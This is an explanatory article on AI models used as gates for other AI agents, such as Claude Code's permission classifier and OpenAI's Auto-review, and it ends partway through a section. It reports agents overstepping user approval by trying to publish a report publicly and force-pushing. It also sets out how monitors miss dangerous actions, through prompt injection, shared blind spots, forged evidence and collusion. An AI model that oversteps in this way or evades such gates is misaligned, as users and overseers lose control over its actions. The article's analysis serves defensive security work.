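# AI systems as gatekeepers for other AI systems: when circularity undermines the guarantee

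## What does it mean for one AI system to gate another?

AI developers increasingly use one AI model to decide what another may read, do or publish. One example comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, is an AI system that carries out tasks through a series of its own actions, such as running commands and editing files. In one session, the agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A second model denied the command before it ran, and the software asked the user what to do next. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists the episode among three that this check prevented within the company. The agent was trying to finish its job in a way that went beyond what the user had approved, a pattern that Anthropic's *How we built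 Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) calls overeager behaviour. Nothing in the account of the episode points to an attacker or a hostile agent.

The second model in this case is a gate, meaning any mechanism that decides whether information reaches an AI system or whether the system's action or output goes ahead. The gated system is the AI system whose inputs, actions or outputs the gate controls. A gate can also be ordinary code, such as a line that forbids uploads to a named site. A deterministic rule like this always gives the same result for the same input, and persuasion has no effect on it.

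Gates that are themselves models have several names. A permission classifier approves or denies an agent's proposed action before it runs, as in the upload case. A redactor removes sensitive passages from a text before another system reads it. A monitor reads another system's activity and flags or blocks what looks dangerous. The term "monitor" is used somewhat differently in AI control, the study of keeping AI systems safe even if they try to subvert their safeguards. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) points out that a monitor in that field usually produces a suspicion score that determines what a human will audit. The monitors in the paper's own experiments decide directly whether an action runs.

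When the gate is a model, trust in one AI system depends on the judgement of another that may share its faults. This is circularity, and how much it matters depends on the gate's position and on what the two systems have in common.

### Where gates stand

The earliest place for a gate is before training, where a filter selects the documents a future model will learn from. The gated system does not yet exist at the time of filtering. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes filtering personal information out of the training data and using safety classifiers against harmful or sensitive material. An error at this stage becomes part of the finished model, and correcting it may require more training.

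A gate can also sit between a working model and the material it reads at run time, such as web pages, files and tool output. The best-known danger is prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in this material, hoping the model will obey it as if it came from the user. Claude Code has a probe that scans incoming material for such instructions. The probe is a soft gate because it adds a warning to suspicious material but still passes it on. A redactor at the same point instead hides text that the model should not see.

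Other gates, such as the permission classifier in the upload case, check actions and outputs. Another example is Auto-review, which OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. When it needs to do something outside those limits, a separate agent approves or denies the request (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026). The same kind of gate can check what an agent writes to others. In *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of groups of agents, one defence sends every new message and tool call to a small judge model. If the judge's score is too high, the defence blocks the tool call or removes the message from the conversation.

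The last position is review after the action. OpenAI (2026) uses an AI agent to investigate security alerts about Codex. The agent examines logs of the original request, the actions and the approval decisions, then passes its analysis to the company's security staff. Because the action has already happened, the reviewer can gate only what follows, such as whether a person looks at the case or whether the agent under review keeps its access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists asynchronous monitoring and blocking interventions under separate headings, but a monitor can move from the first category to the second. OpenAI also monitors its internal coding sessions, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a faster version of that monitor could eventually check actions before they happen.

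### Misses, false blocks and the threshold

A gate can go wrong in two ways. Its miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous items it lets through. Its false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items it stops. The two rates have different denominators, which is easy to forget when harmless items vastly outnumber dangerous ones.

Many gates produce a score rather than a plain yes or no. The judge in *ORBIT* gives each action a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold, set at 0.5 by default. Microsoft Community Hub's *The Agentic Gatekeeper* describes a similar design in which a model returns probabilities and code applies simple thresholds to allow the action, block it or refer it to a human. Comparing the score with a threshold is deterministic, but the score is still a model's judgement, so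 the decision can be no more reliable than that judgement.

Lowering a gate's threshold catches more dangerous actions but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous and 9,980 harmless. With the threshold at 0.5, the gate blocks 16 dangerous actions and 50 harmless ones, so its miss rate is 20% and its false-block rate is about 0.5%. The developer then lowers the threshold to 0.2, so the gate also blocks less suspicious actions. It now blocks 19 dangerous actions and 998 harmless ones, which cuts the miss rate to 5% but raises the false-block rate to 10%. The gate catches three more dangerous actions but blocks 948 more harmless ones, and fewer than one in fifty blocked actions is now dangerous.

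No threshold removes this trade-off. A better gate can lower both the miss rate and the false-block rate, and so can a better arrangement of gates, up to a point. Anthropic's permission classifier has two stages. The first is a quick filter that misses few dangerous actions but blocks far too much. The second is slower and reconsiders only what the filter blocked. It reverses most of the false blocks but, as Anthropic acknowledges, also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

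The miss rate is harder to estimate than the false-block rate because it requires identifying which items were dangerous. Another model often does this, and then the measurement is circular as well as the gate.

### Why developers give the job to a model

One reason to use an AI gatekeeper is the volume of actions that need review. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user. Anthropic says manual approval requires dozens or hundreds of security decisions per developer per day, and people who approve that many requests tend to stop reading them.

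Review afterwards involves even larger numbers. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. Anthropic discovered that its filters against biological-weapons content had been off for 133 million chats with contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company then ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn in those chats, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. After setting aside those from Anthropic's own teams and from test exercises, staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. No human team could have read every chat, but a harmful one that Sonnet 5 wrongly passed would have had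 little chance of reaching a human reader, so the reliability of this finding depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses harmful chats.

Automated searches do miss things at this scale. In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into real third-party systems during security tests. The agents found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth. Staff came across it while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator.

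The other reason is that many of the decisions are hard to reduce to fixed rules. Sending code to a company's private repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public one may be a leak. Ordinary software can look up whether a repository is public, but it has much more trouble judging whether a passage is confidential or whether the user's words covered a particular act. Anthropic's instructions for configuring Claude Code's classifier give the example of a force-push, a command that overwrites the history of a shared project. Asking the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises one, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not. The classifier's own rules are therefore written in prose, and Anthropic advises administrators to describe their systems as they would to a new engineer.

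This flexibility makes decisions less predictable. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security systems, and they do not offer it as a guarantee of security. Both companies use fixed limits to settle the easy cases and send the rest to the model. Claude Code, for example, allows most file edits within the project folder without consulting the classifier. The model therefore handles the cases where judgement matters most and where a shared error of judgement would do the most damage.

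### How a gate can resemble the system it gates

Having a separate model approve an agent's actions can help. OpenAI trains the main Codex agent to complete the user's task, and Trębacz and colleagues argue that this creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether a proposed action should run. But its separate role does not make it an independent system, since it "is itself a Codex agent", according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation.

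A gate is most similar to the system it gates when both are the same model. Anthropic uses this arrangement, called self-assessment, to detect misuse. Right after Claude replies to a user, it receives a short instruction to judge whether the conversation involved a harmful request, with the whole conversation still in its context. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These results are measured against the classifier's verdicts, so a harmful conversation that both models passed does not count as a miss. The method is still worth using because it takes little extra computation, improves as the model does, and has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not found.

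An agent and its gate can also end up being the same model by default. Claude Code normally sends its classifier requests to Claude Sonnet 5, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it may fall back on the model running the session if Sonnet 5 is unavailable. The agent and gate are then two copies of one model with different instructions. The risk is that the gate will be too lenient, because whatever led the model to choose an action may also lead it to approve that action.

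Different models can still share a lineage, meaning the base model, developer and training data they come from. A Claude Sonnet model that checks a Claude Opus agent, for example, shares a lineage with it. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* explains that models built on the same foundation, or with similar data and techniques, tend to share blind spots as well as abilities, so their agreement may be a shared error. Buying the second model from another company may not help if both companies trained on much the same material. Shared blind spots lead to correlated failure, in which two gates, or a gate and the agent it checks, go wrong on the same items more often than they would if their errors were independent.

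Whether gates rely on the same evidence does not depend on how their models were built. Zanolini gives the example of an agent that proposes to pay a supplier's invoice while three strong models check the payment. All three read the same invoice e-mail, which an attacker has forged to include a different bank account. The forged e-mail misleads all three, so they approve the payment. Zanolini defines a source as one independent record against which a gate can check an action. By that definition, the three models share one source and amount to one monitor. Three cheaper models that read the invoice, the company's own vendor record and the supplier's portal would do better here, even if they were copies of one another.

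OpenAI and Anthropic have made different choices about how much evidence the agent and its reviewer share. OpenAI's reviewer typically receives a condensed transcript that includes the agent's tool output, so some of what misled the agent may also mislead the reviewer. Anthropic removes tool output and the agent's own explanations from what its classifier reads, so the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to prompt injection. Its agent and classifier still both read the user's messages and the same file of project instructions. Anthropic presents the shared file as a convenience because one line in it steers both.

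The last way the two systems can be alike is in their interests, meaning the goals that training has given each of them. A gate and a gated system might both favour an outcome that their developer would reject, even if they are different models and have read different documents. The resulting failure is collusion, in which the gate recognises that an action is dangerous and lets it through anyway. Better evidence would not correct this failure, because the gate has not mistaken the facts.

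## What would a gate need in order to give a guarantee?

A developer who promises that a gate will keep an AI system safe may be making any of three claims. A zero-miss claim is that no dangerous item ever passes. A rate claim is that at most a stated share of dangerous items, say 5%, passes on a stated kind of traffic, such as ordinary coding sessions. A comparative claim is that fewer dangerous items pass than before. OpenAI declines to offer Auto-review as a guarantee of security, which rules out a zero-miss claim but is compatible with the two weaker ones.

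### The evidence behind each claim

Comparative claims are the easiest to support. If a gate can only block, and nothing else changes, adding it cannot let more through, so stopping a single dangerous action is enough to prove an improvement. But other things usually do change. Auto-review gives approvals that would otherwise come from people, so it should be compared with those people, including the ones who have stopped reading the requests. A team may also give an agent riskier work once a gate is in place. The evidence therefore has to come from the same kind of traffic under both arrangements, with dangerous items identified in the same way.

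A claim about a gate's miss rate requires a sample of dangerous items, a way of knowing they are dangerous without relying on the gate, and a count of the misses. Suppose a gate catches all *n* dangerous items in a random sample. A gate with a true miss rate of *p* would catch them all with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. Catching all 300 items in a sample therefore supports a claim of "at most 1%" with 95% confidence, and "at most 0.1%" requires about 3,000. Dangerous items are rare in real traffic, so testers often have to write their own, and the claim then covers only items like the ones they wrote. The claim also stops holding when an attacker chooses the traffic, because an attacker who finds one action that passes can try it again, and the gate's average miss rate over a sample is a poor measure of that risk.

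No sample can support a zero-miss claim, because 3/*n* never reaches zero. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, makes a similar point about "tiger teams", groups that test a system by trying to break into it. Anderson wrote that no known team had yet failed, but that a failure would show only that the system's security was unknown. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) traces the difficulty to the negative form of the requirement. To prove that nobody can misuse a system, its designers must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. A zero-miss claim therefore needs an argument about how the gate works that covers all inputs.

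### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for such arguments since Anderson's report. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that one of them might be hostile. Anderson proposed a reference monitor. Every time a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program may do for its user. The list is in effect a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and permitted operations such as reading or writing in the cells.

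Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because anyone who can alter it can alter its answers. The system must always invoke it. If some programs run without the check, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

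Few systems of the time came close. The HIS 635, one of the computers Anderson examined, had a hardware check that kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But its operating system, GCOS III, mostly ran with that check suspended, even when doing a task for a user, so the check was not always invoked. If GCOS III is counted as part of the monitor, then the monitor was too large, because GCOS III and its supporting software came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Anderson thought the successful break-ins were enough to show that the system was not tamperproof either.

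Several of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles apply to AI gates. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and being suspicious of shortcuts that reuse an earlier approval. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small so that people can inspect the code for flaws that open unwanted paths, which go unnoticed in normal use. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held by different people or programs, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat the protection.

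### What counts as an independent filter

Governments apply these ideas where a classified network exchanges files with a less trusted one. The equipment at the border, called a cross-domain solution, inspects everything that crosses and blocks whatever does not meet its rules. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures from the US standards agency NIST, includes a safeguard for such borders, numbered AC-4(27). This safeguard specifies redundant and independent filters for each type of data, so that no single filter is a point of failure. NIST defines independence as "a different code base and supporting libraries", along with multiple, independent system processes. Its example is two JPEG filters that use different vendors' JPEG libraries. If both used the same library, one bug in it could let the same malicious image past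 both.

The next entry in the catalogue, AC-4(28), specifies that the filters run in series, so that every file has to go through each one. Parallel filters for the same type of data can let a file bypass a filter.

Even with these measures, the agencies that write the guidance don't claim that a gate will catch everything in complicated material. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) recommends blocking everything by default, passing only data that matches a known good pattern, and limiting the types of data allowed. It also says there are effectively unlimited ways to hide information inside valid data, so a border that handles complex files can reduce leakage but is unlikely to eliminate it. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, similarly treats cross-domain security as a way to understand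 and mitigate risk rather than as a single appliance that removes it. Most language-model gates have to judge ordinary prose, which is about as complex as data gets.

### A different code base for a language model

AC-4(27) does not translate directly to language models, because a model's behaviour comes less from its code than from its weights, the numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Two gates that ran the same weights in separate processes on different vendors' software would arguably satisfy the wording of the control, but they would make nearly all the same mistakes.

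The closest equivalent of a different code base is a model from a separate training run that started from a different base model. A fine-tuned copy is more like the same JPEG library with new settings, so it does not qualify. The supporting libraries correspond to whatever else shaped the weights: the training documents, the people who rated the answers, and any examples that another model wrote. A model trained on a rival model's outputs shares a supporting library with that rival, even if the two companies have nothing else in common. Separate processes correspond to separate sessions with separate instructions.

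This standard is harder to apply than the original. An engineer can find out which image library a filter uses, but AI developers rarely publish a full account of their training data. The JPEG format is also published, so two teams can each build a filter from it without copying each other. No such specification exists for "dangerous", so both models have to learn its meaning from examples of human judgement, possibly the same ones. A buyer therefore cannot establish that the models are independent just by looking at their origins. The direct test is to give both models the same dangerous items and count how many they both miss. NIST has proposed versions of its controls for single AI agents and for groups of agents.

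### A language model as reference monitor

A language-model gate can meet the requirement that the system always invoke it, because this depends on the software around the model. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a gate made of ordinary code that every tool call from an agent must go through. A language model could be used in the same place. A failure to invoke the gate has nothing to do with the gate's judgement. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for 133 million chats, so even a perfect filter would have caught nothing in them. Under Anderson's rule, the security mechanism also includes the code that decides what may skip the check, such as the code that lets most edits inside the project folder skip Claude Code's classifier.

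A gate can also check the wrong thing. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) points out that a single command, such as one that runs a script, can change files and contact the network in ways that are hard to predict from its text. A gate that reads only the command may therefore approve it without examining what it does.

A language-model gate can be made only partly tamper-proof. ARM runs in a separate process where the agent cannot change its rules, and a developer can protect a model's weights in the same way. But a language-model gate also has to read text written by the agent or an outsider, and it receives its own instructions as text too. This makes prompt injection possible, which Sistla and colleagues cite as one reason a model that reviews commands cannot provide a formal guarantee. A table of permitted operations is not vulnerable to prompt injection. Removing tool output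 from the classifier's input, as Anthropic does, leaves fewer ways to inject prompts, but the classifier still has to read the proposed action.

A language model plainly fails the requirement that the mechanism be small enough to verify. Anderson thought a few hundred thousand instructions were too many, and each of those at least had a definite meaning. Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody can work out from them how the model will treat every possible input. Making the model give the same answer each time does not solve this, because people may still be unable to predict what that answer will be. A much smaller model would not be enough either, because verifying a gate requires a precise statement of what it should block, and developers use models largely for decisions where they cannot write one.

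Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that a system refuse access by default and grant it only when it finds a reason to. A mistake in such a system tends to block something legitimate, and the user soon complains. If a monitor instead passes everything it doesn't identify as dangerous, its mistakes let dangerous things through and may go unnoticed.

By itself, a language-model gate can support a rate claim or a comparative claim. Ordinary code around it can add an absolute guarantee, for example that no upload happens without the model's approval. That guarantee covers only the procedure, so the share of approvals that are wrong must still be measured.

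### What a verified gate can promise

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) gives an example of a zero-miss claim for a gate that meets Anderson's requirements. It contains a proof that, whatever actions an agent proposes, the ones its monitor allows will comply with a written contract. The proof assumes nothing about how the language model behaves, but it does assume that every relevant action reaches the monitor and that the software describes each action correctly.

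Tether, which Sistla and colleagues built for coding agents, shows how much a guarantee depends on those assumptions. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, observes what the command does, and makes the effects real only if they comply with a policy. The policy is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, so whoever writes it can prove that it rules out, say, any network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. Tether enforces such a rule by tracking where information flows. In tests on two sets of coding tasks, it blocked every attack within its scope, but it also stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one set and 5.0% on the other.

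The proof covers only the policy. The team used fuzzing, which means running large numbers of generated cases, to check the step that translates a command's observed effects into the policy's terms. The perfect score is also a test result, based on 344 attack runs across the two sets. Even if all of those runs had been in scope and a fair sample, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 0.9%.

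Sistla and colleagues also exclude from their guarantee attacks that break no rule about files, networks or privileges and do harm only through their meaning. For example, an agent might write a subtly wrong calculation into a file it is allowed to edit. They argue that no formal gate could stop such attacks without blocking useful work. *Kairos* (2026) finds a related limit in any monitor that must release or refuse an action at once. Such a monitor can enforce only rules whose violation is visible in the events so far, but authorisation often depends on what the user intended, so the monitor has to err towards blocking legitimate work or towards releasing attacks. *Kairos* proposes holding some effects back and deciding on them later. This lets a monitor enforce more rules, but someone must still determine what the user wanted.

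So people can claim zero misses for rules they can state exactly, but much of what they want from an AI gatekeeper isn't covered by such rules.

### Who checks the checker?

If a second model measures a gate's miss rate, a third may need to check the second, and so on. A long chain of checks is harmless if it ends in something that people have established independently, but it undermines the guarantee if it leads back to the gate itself.

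Anderson dealt with a version of this problem in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. A system's security controls offer little protection if the compiler has inserted a hidden way around them. Anderson advised either certifying the compiler or checking its output independently. With the second option, an untrusted tool can do the work, provided something else verifies the result. Similarly, an unreliable AI model could write one of Tether's proofs, because Lean's small proof-checking core would reject the proof if it were invalid. Someone would still have to read the policy to see whether it forbids the right things. Sistla and colleagues list everything they must trust for their guarantee to hold. The list is long and includes the operating system's kernel, the software that traces commands, and Lean itself, but it does not include a language model.

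A measurement of a gate's miss rate can be circular without anyone noticing, because the model used to check the gate may share its blind spots. Suppose a gate misses 100 of 1,000 dangerous actions, a true miss rate of 10%. The developer does not know which actions are dangerous and asks a second model to label them. The labeller also misses 100 and marks the other 900 as dangerous. If its mistakes are unrelated to the gate's, about 90 of the gate's misses will be among those 900, and the measured miss rate will be correct at about 10%. If the labeller overlooks 90 of the 100 actions that the gate missed, only 10 of the gate's misses remain among the 900, and the measured rate is 1.1%. If it overlooks all 100, the measured rate is zero. The labeller is equally accurate in all three cases, and only the overlap between its mistakes and the gate's changes.

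One way to avoid the circularity is to plant test actions that are dangerous by construction. The person who wrote them knows what they do, so no model is needed to establish whether they are dangerous. Another is to use facts that don't depend on anyone's judgement, such as whether a confidential file appeared on a public site. Both work only for the kinds of danger that somebody thought to plant or was able to observe.

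People can end it too, but making a person the final reviewer is not enough. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that human reviewers are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, and that they may do worse as the material gets longer or more frequent. An AI-written summary is the obvious help for a reviewer with thousands of agent transcripts to read. If the model writing the summary has the same blind spots as the gate, it may leave out the passage the gate misjudged, and the reviewer will approve the gate's mistake.

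## How do AI permission gates for coding agents work, and what do they miss?

Claude Code used to ask its user before it changed a file, ran a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each. Developers call this approval fatigue. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most requests are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them for approval, which suggests that users object when they read what they are asked to approve.

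Tired users also turn off the permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which allows almost any program to run. An AI gate therefore often replaces a check that nobody is really doing. Whether it is an improvement depends on whether it is compared with that lack of review or with a careful human reviewer.

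### How auto mode reaches a decision

Auto mode is the Claude Code setting in which a permission classifier, instead of the user, decides whether to approve actions. Anthropic released it in March 2026, and interactive sessions on every plan now usually start in it. Each proposed action goes through a fixed series of checks, and the first check that applies determines the outcome.

Ordinary code first checks for rules in which the user or the user's organisation has allowed an action, forbidden it or required a prompt every time. Auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run any code, because such a rule would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. The software then approves tools on a built-in allowlist, such as file search, none of which can change anything. It also approves edits to files inside the project folder, except for a set of protected files. Anthropic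 leaves these edits unchecked because developers can inspect them later through version control, which records each change.

Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The classifier first gives a one-word answer without reasoning, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the classifier runs again on the same input, but with a final instruction to reason carefully. According to Anthropic, this second stage takes little extra compute because it can reuse most of the first stage's computation. But because both stages use the same evidence, the second adds much less independence than a separate gate would.

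The classifier applies its written rules in order of precedence. Hard denies come first, and nothing the user says can override them. The built-in hard deny covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Soft denies come next and cover destructive actions such as force-pushes and production deployments. A written exception can override a soft deny, and so can a user request that names the exact action.

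A hard deny rule is written in prose, and the classifier, itself a model, decides which actions it covers, so the block is unconditional only once the classifier recognises that the rule applies. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the ordinary permission settings, which blocks the action before the classifier is involved. Code enforces that rule reliably, but only against commands in the form the rule describes.

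When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the software goes back to asking the user. In March, the software ended unattended runs at this limit, since they have no user to ask. According to the current documentation, the software still stops the blocked action but lets the agent keep working, so this backstop is now weaker in unattended sessions. The software is stricter when the review itself fails. Many sessions now send actions to Anthropic's servers for review, and Claude Code denies an action if the server returns no verdict.

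The prompt-injection probe adds warnings to incoming material before the agent reads it. An attack that gets past the probe must still get the agent to take an action that the classifier will accept, and the classifier has not read the text that misled the agent.

An agent can also delegate tasks to subagents, which are other AI agents. The classifier checks each task before the subagent starts. Without this check, anything the main agent asked for would look as if a person had authorised it, because the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages in the subagent's session. Each of the subagent's actions then goes through the normal checks. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews the whole job in case hostile material redirected the subagent partway through. If this review finds a problem, it only adds a warning to the subagent's report, which the main agent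 still receives.

### What the classifier does not read

Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the classifier so that it cannot sway the classifier's decisions. For example, an agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and a classifier that read this might allow it. Anthropic also withholds tool results to protect against instructions planted by outsiders. Before settling on this design, Anthropic tested a classifier that also read the agent's messages and tool results, and it did worse on the company's test set of overeager actions. A version that read only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested.

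Because the classifier does not receive tool results, it lacks facts that the agent has. For example, it may have no information about whether a code repository is public, even after the agent has run a command to find out. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps with facts that the software collects itself. The software now checks whether the destination of an upload is public, private or trusted. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier. These checks are new sources in Zanolini's sense, and they do not depend on the agent's account of the situation.

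A larger gap, which Sistla and colleagues built Tether to close, is that the text of a command may not show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a common command for deleting temporary files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so it might remove only temporary output in one project and the source code and its whole history in another. Auto mode's instructions tell the classifier to judge an action's real effects. It can do so for a script that the agent has just written, because the script appears among the agent's actions, but the contents of a script that was already in the project do not appear there.

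Wu and colleagues built Caper, a gate that also runs each command in isolation first but then has a model read a short report of the effects and decide whether to keep them. They compared it with six existing systems, including auto mode, on 102 tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a tool. Between 35.3% and 94.1% of the tasks ended in harm under the existing systems, compared with 7.8% under Caper. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the twins. The team designed these tasks to expose the weakness Caper addresses, so the gap is probably close to the largest one could find. The gap was smaller on 682 tasks from another group's benchmark, where 6.7% ended in harm under Caper and 14.8% to 21.2% under the others. Wu and colleagues also used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so their results apply more to auto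 mode's design than to the product Anthropic ships.

### What auto mode missed

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before the March release.

| | False blocks: 10,000 actions by Anthropic staff | Misses: 52 real overeager actions | Misses: 1,000 synthetic data-theft attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage would cut false blocks from 850 to 40, but the miss rate on real overeager actions rises from 6.6% to 17%. The design explains the direction of this change, since the second stage can add misses but never remove them, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

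A 17% miss rate on 52 actions means nine misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30% for the true rate. The first stage's 6.6% is probably an average over repeated runs, because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%). Its interval is roughly 2% to 17%. Anthropic would need around 600 real cases to estimate a miss rate near 17% to within three percentage points. It had 52 because each one required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice.

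That last condition may also make the figure too low. The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may also tend to overlook. The figures also describe an older classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the default is now Sonnet 5, with more evidence and more rules.

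In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. It treated one user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but found no version that helped more than it hurt. The classifier's mistake is close to that of an overeager agent, which also infers more permission from a vague request than the user gave.

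*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 vague requests, in which the user's purpose was clear but the target, the scope or the level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones. Part of the reason is that 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks. The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did check, blocking 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so a block on these requests was no sign of danger.

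Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workload is so different. How much their result matters depends on how often users leave the limits of a task unstated, and *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) observes that users rarely list what is off-limits. The study ran four coding agents on 500 harmless tasks. When the researchers removed only the statement of what the user consented to, Claude Code's rate of overstepping rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The gate is therefore weakest on the kind of request that makes the agent most likely to overstep, which is a reason not to multiply the two error rates as if they were independent.

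### How Auto-review differs

OpenAI's Auto-review depends much more on its sandbox, where Codex works without review. Codex sends the reviewer a request before it runs a command outside the sandbox, contacts a blocked network address, edits files beyond its permitted folders, opens a new website or uses certain connected apps. At its release in April 2026, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to reason only briefly. Trębacz and colleagues report that stronger models were better at judging both the risk and the user's intention, which is a reason not to use a weaker model as the reviewer.

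The reviewer receives tool output, the user's messages and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It therefore has some of the facts that auto mode's classifier lacks, but the agent's own account can influence its decision. It can also make read-only checks, which would give it information that doesn't come through the agent, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

After a denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to seek the same result another way. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can authorise one retry of a denied action, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which can deny it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

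OpenAI says that Auto-review cuts the number of stops for human approval roughly 200-fold. Its snapshot of 10,000 actions measures only these interruptions, not how many of the 713 actions the reviewer approved were dangerous. OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that its users had approved. That figure measures agreement with users, and OpenAI built Auto-review partly because people approve requests without fully understanding the consequences.

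Trębacz and colleagues measure safety by recall, the share of dangerous items that a gate catches. Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection attacks. The prompt-injection figure covers running outside code, exposing secrets and uploading data, and it falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. OpenAI says the reviewer passed most of the additional cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed. If they were right, some of those misses are labeling errors. Recall was 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench, a test set for monitors, but a single denial anywhere in a run counted as catching it.

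OpenAI's miss rate of 9.7% can't safely be compared with Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI's overeager cases were synthetic and Anthropic's classifier missed far fewer synthetic attempts than real ones. OpenAI also had people and AI systems try to defeat Auto-review, a practice called red-teaming, and found that some inputs could mislead it into approving commands without the user's approval. The company was still fixing these cases in April and did not expect this kind of system ever to provide deterministic guarantees. It has since updated Auto-review. Vaughan (2026), in *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem*, reports that a release on 5 August introduced safer review settings for models with strong hacking abilities.

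### Testers against the classifier

Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic compared it with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, where they approved or rejected permission requests. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

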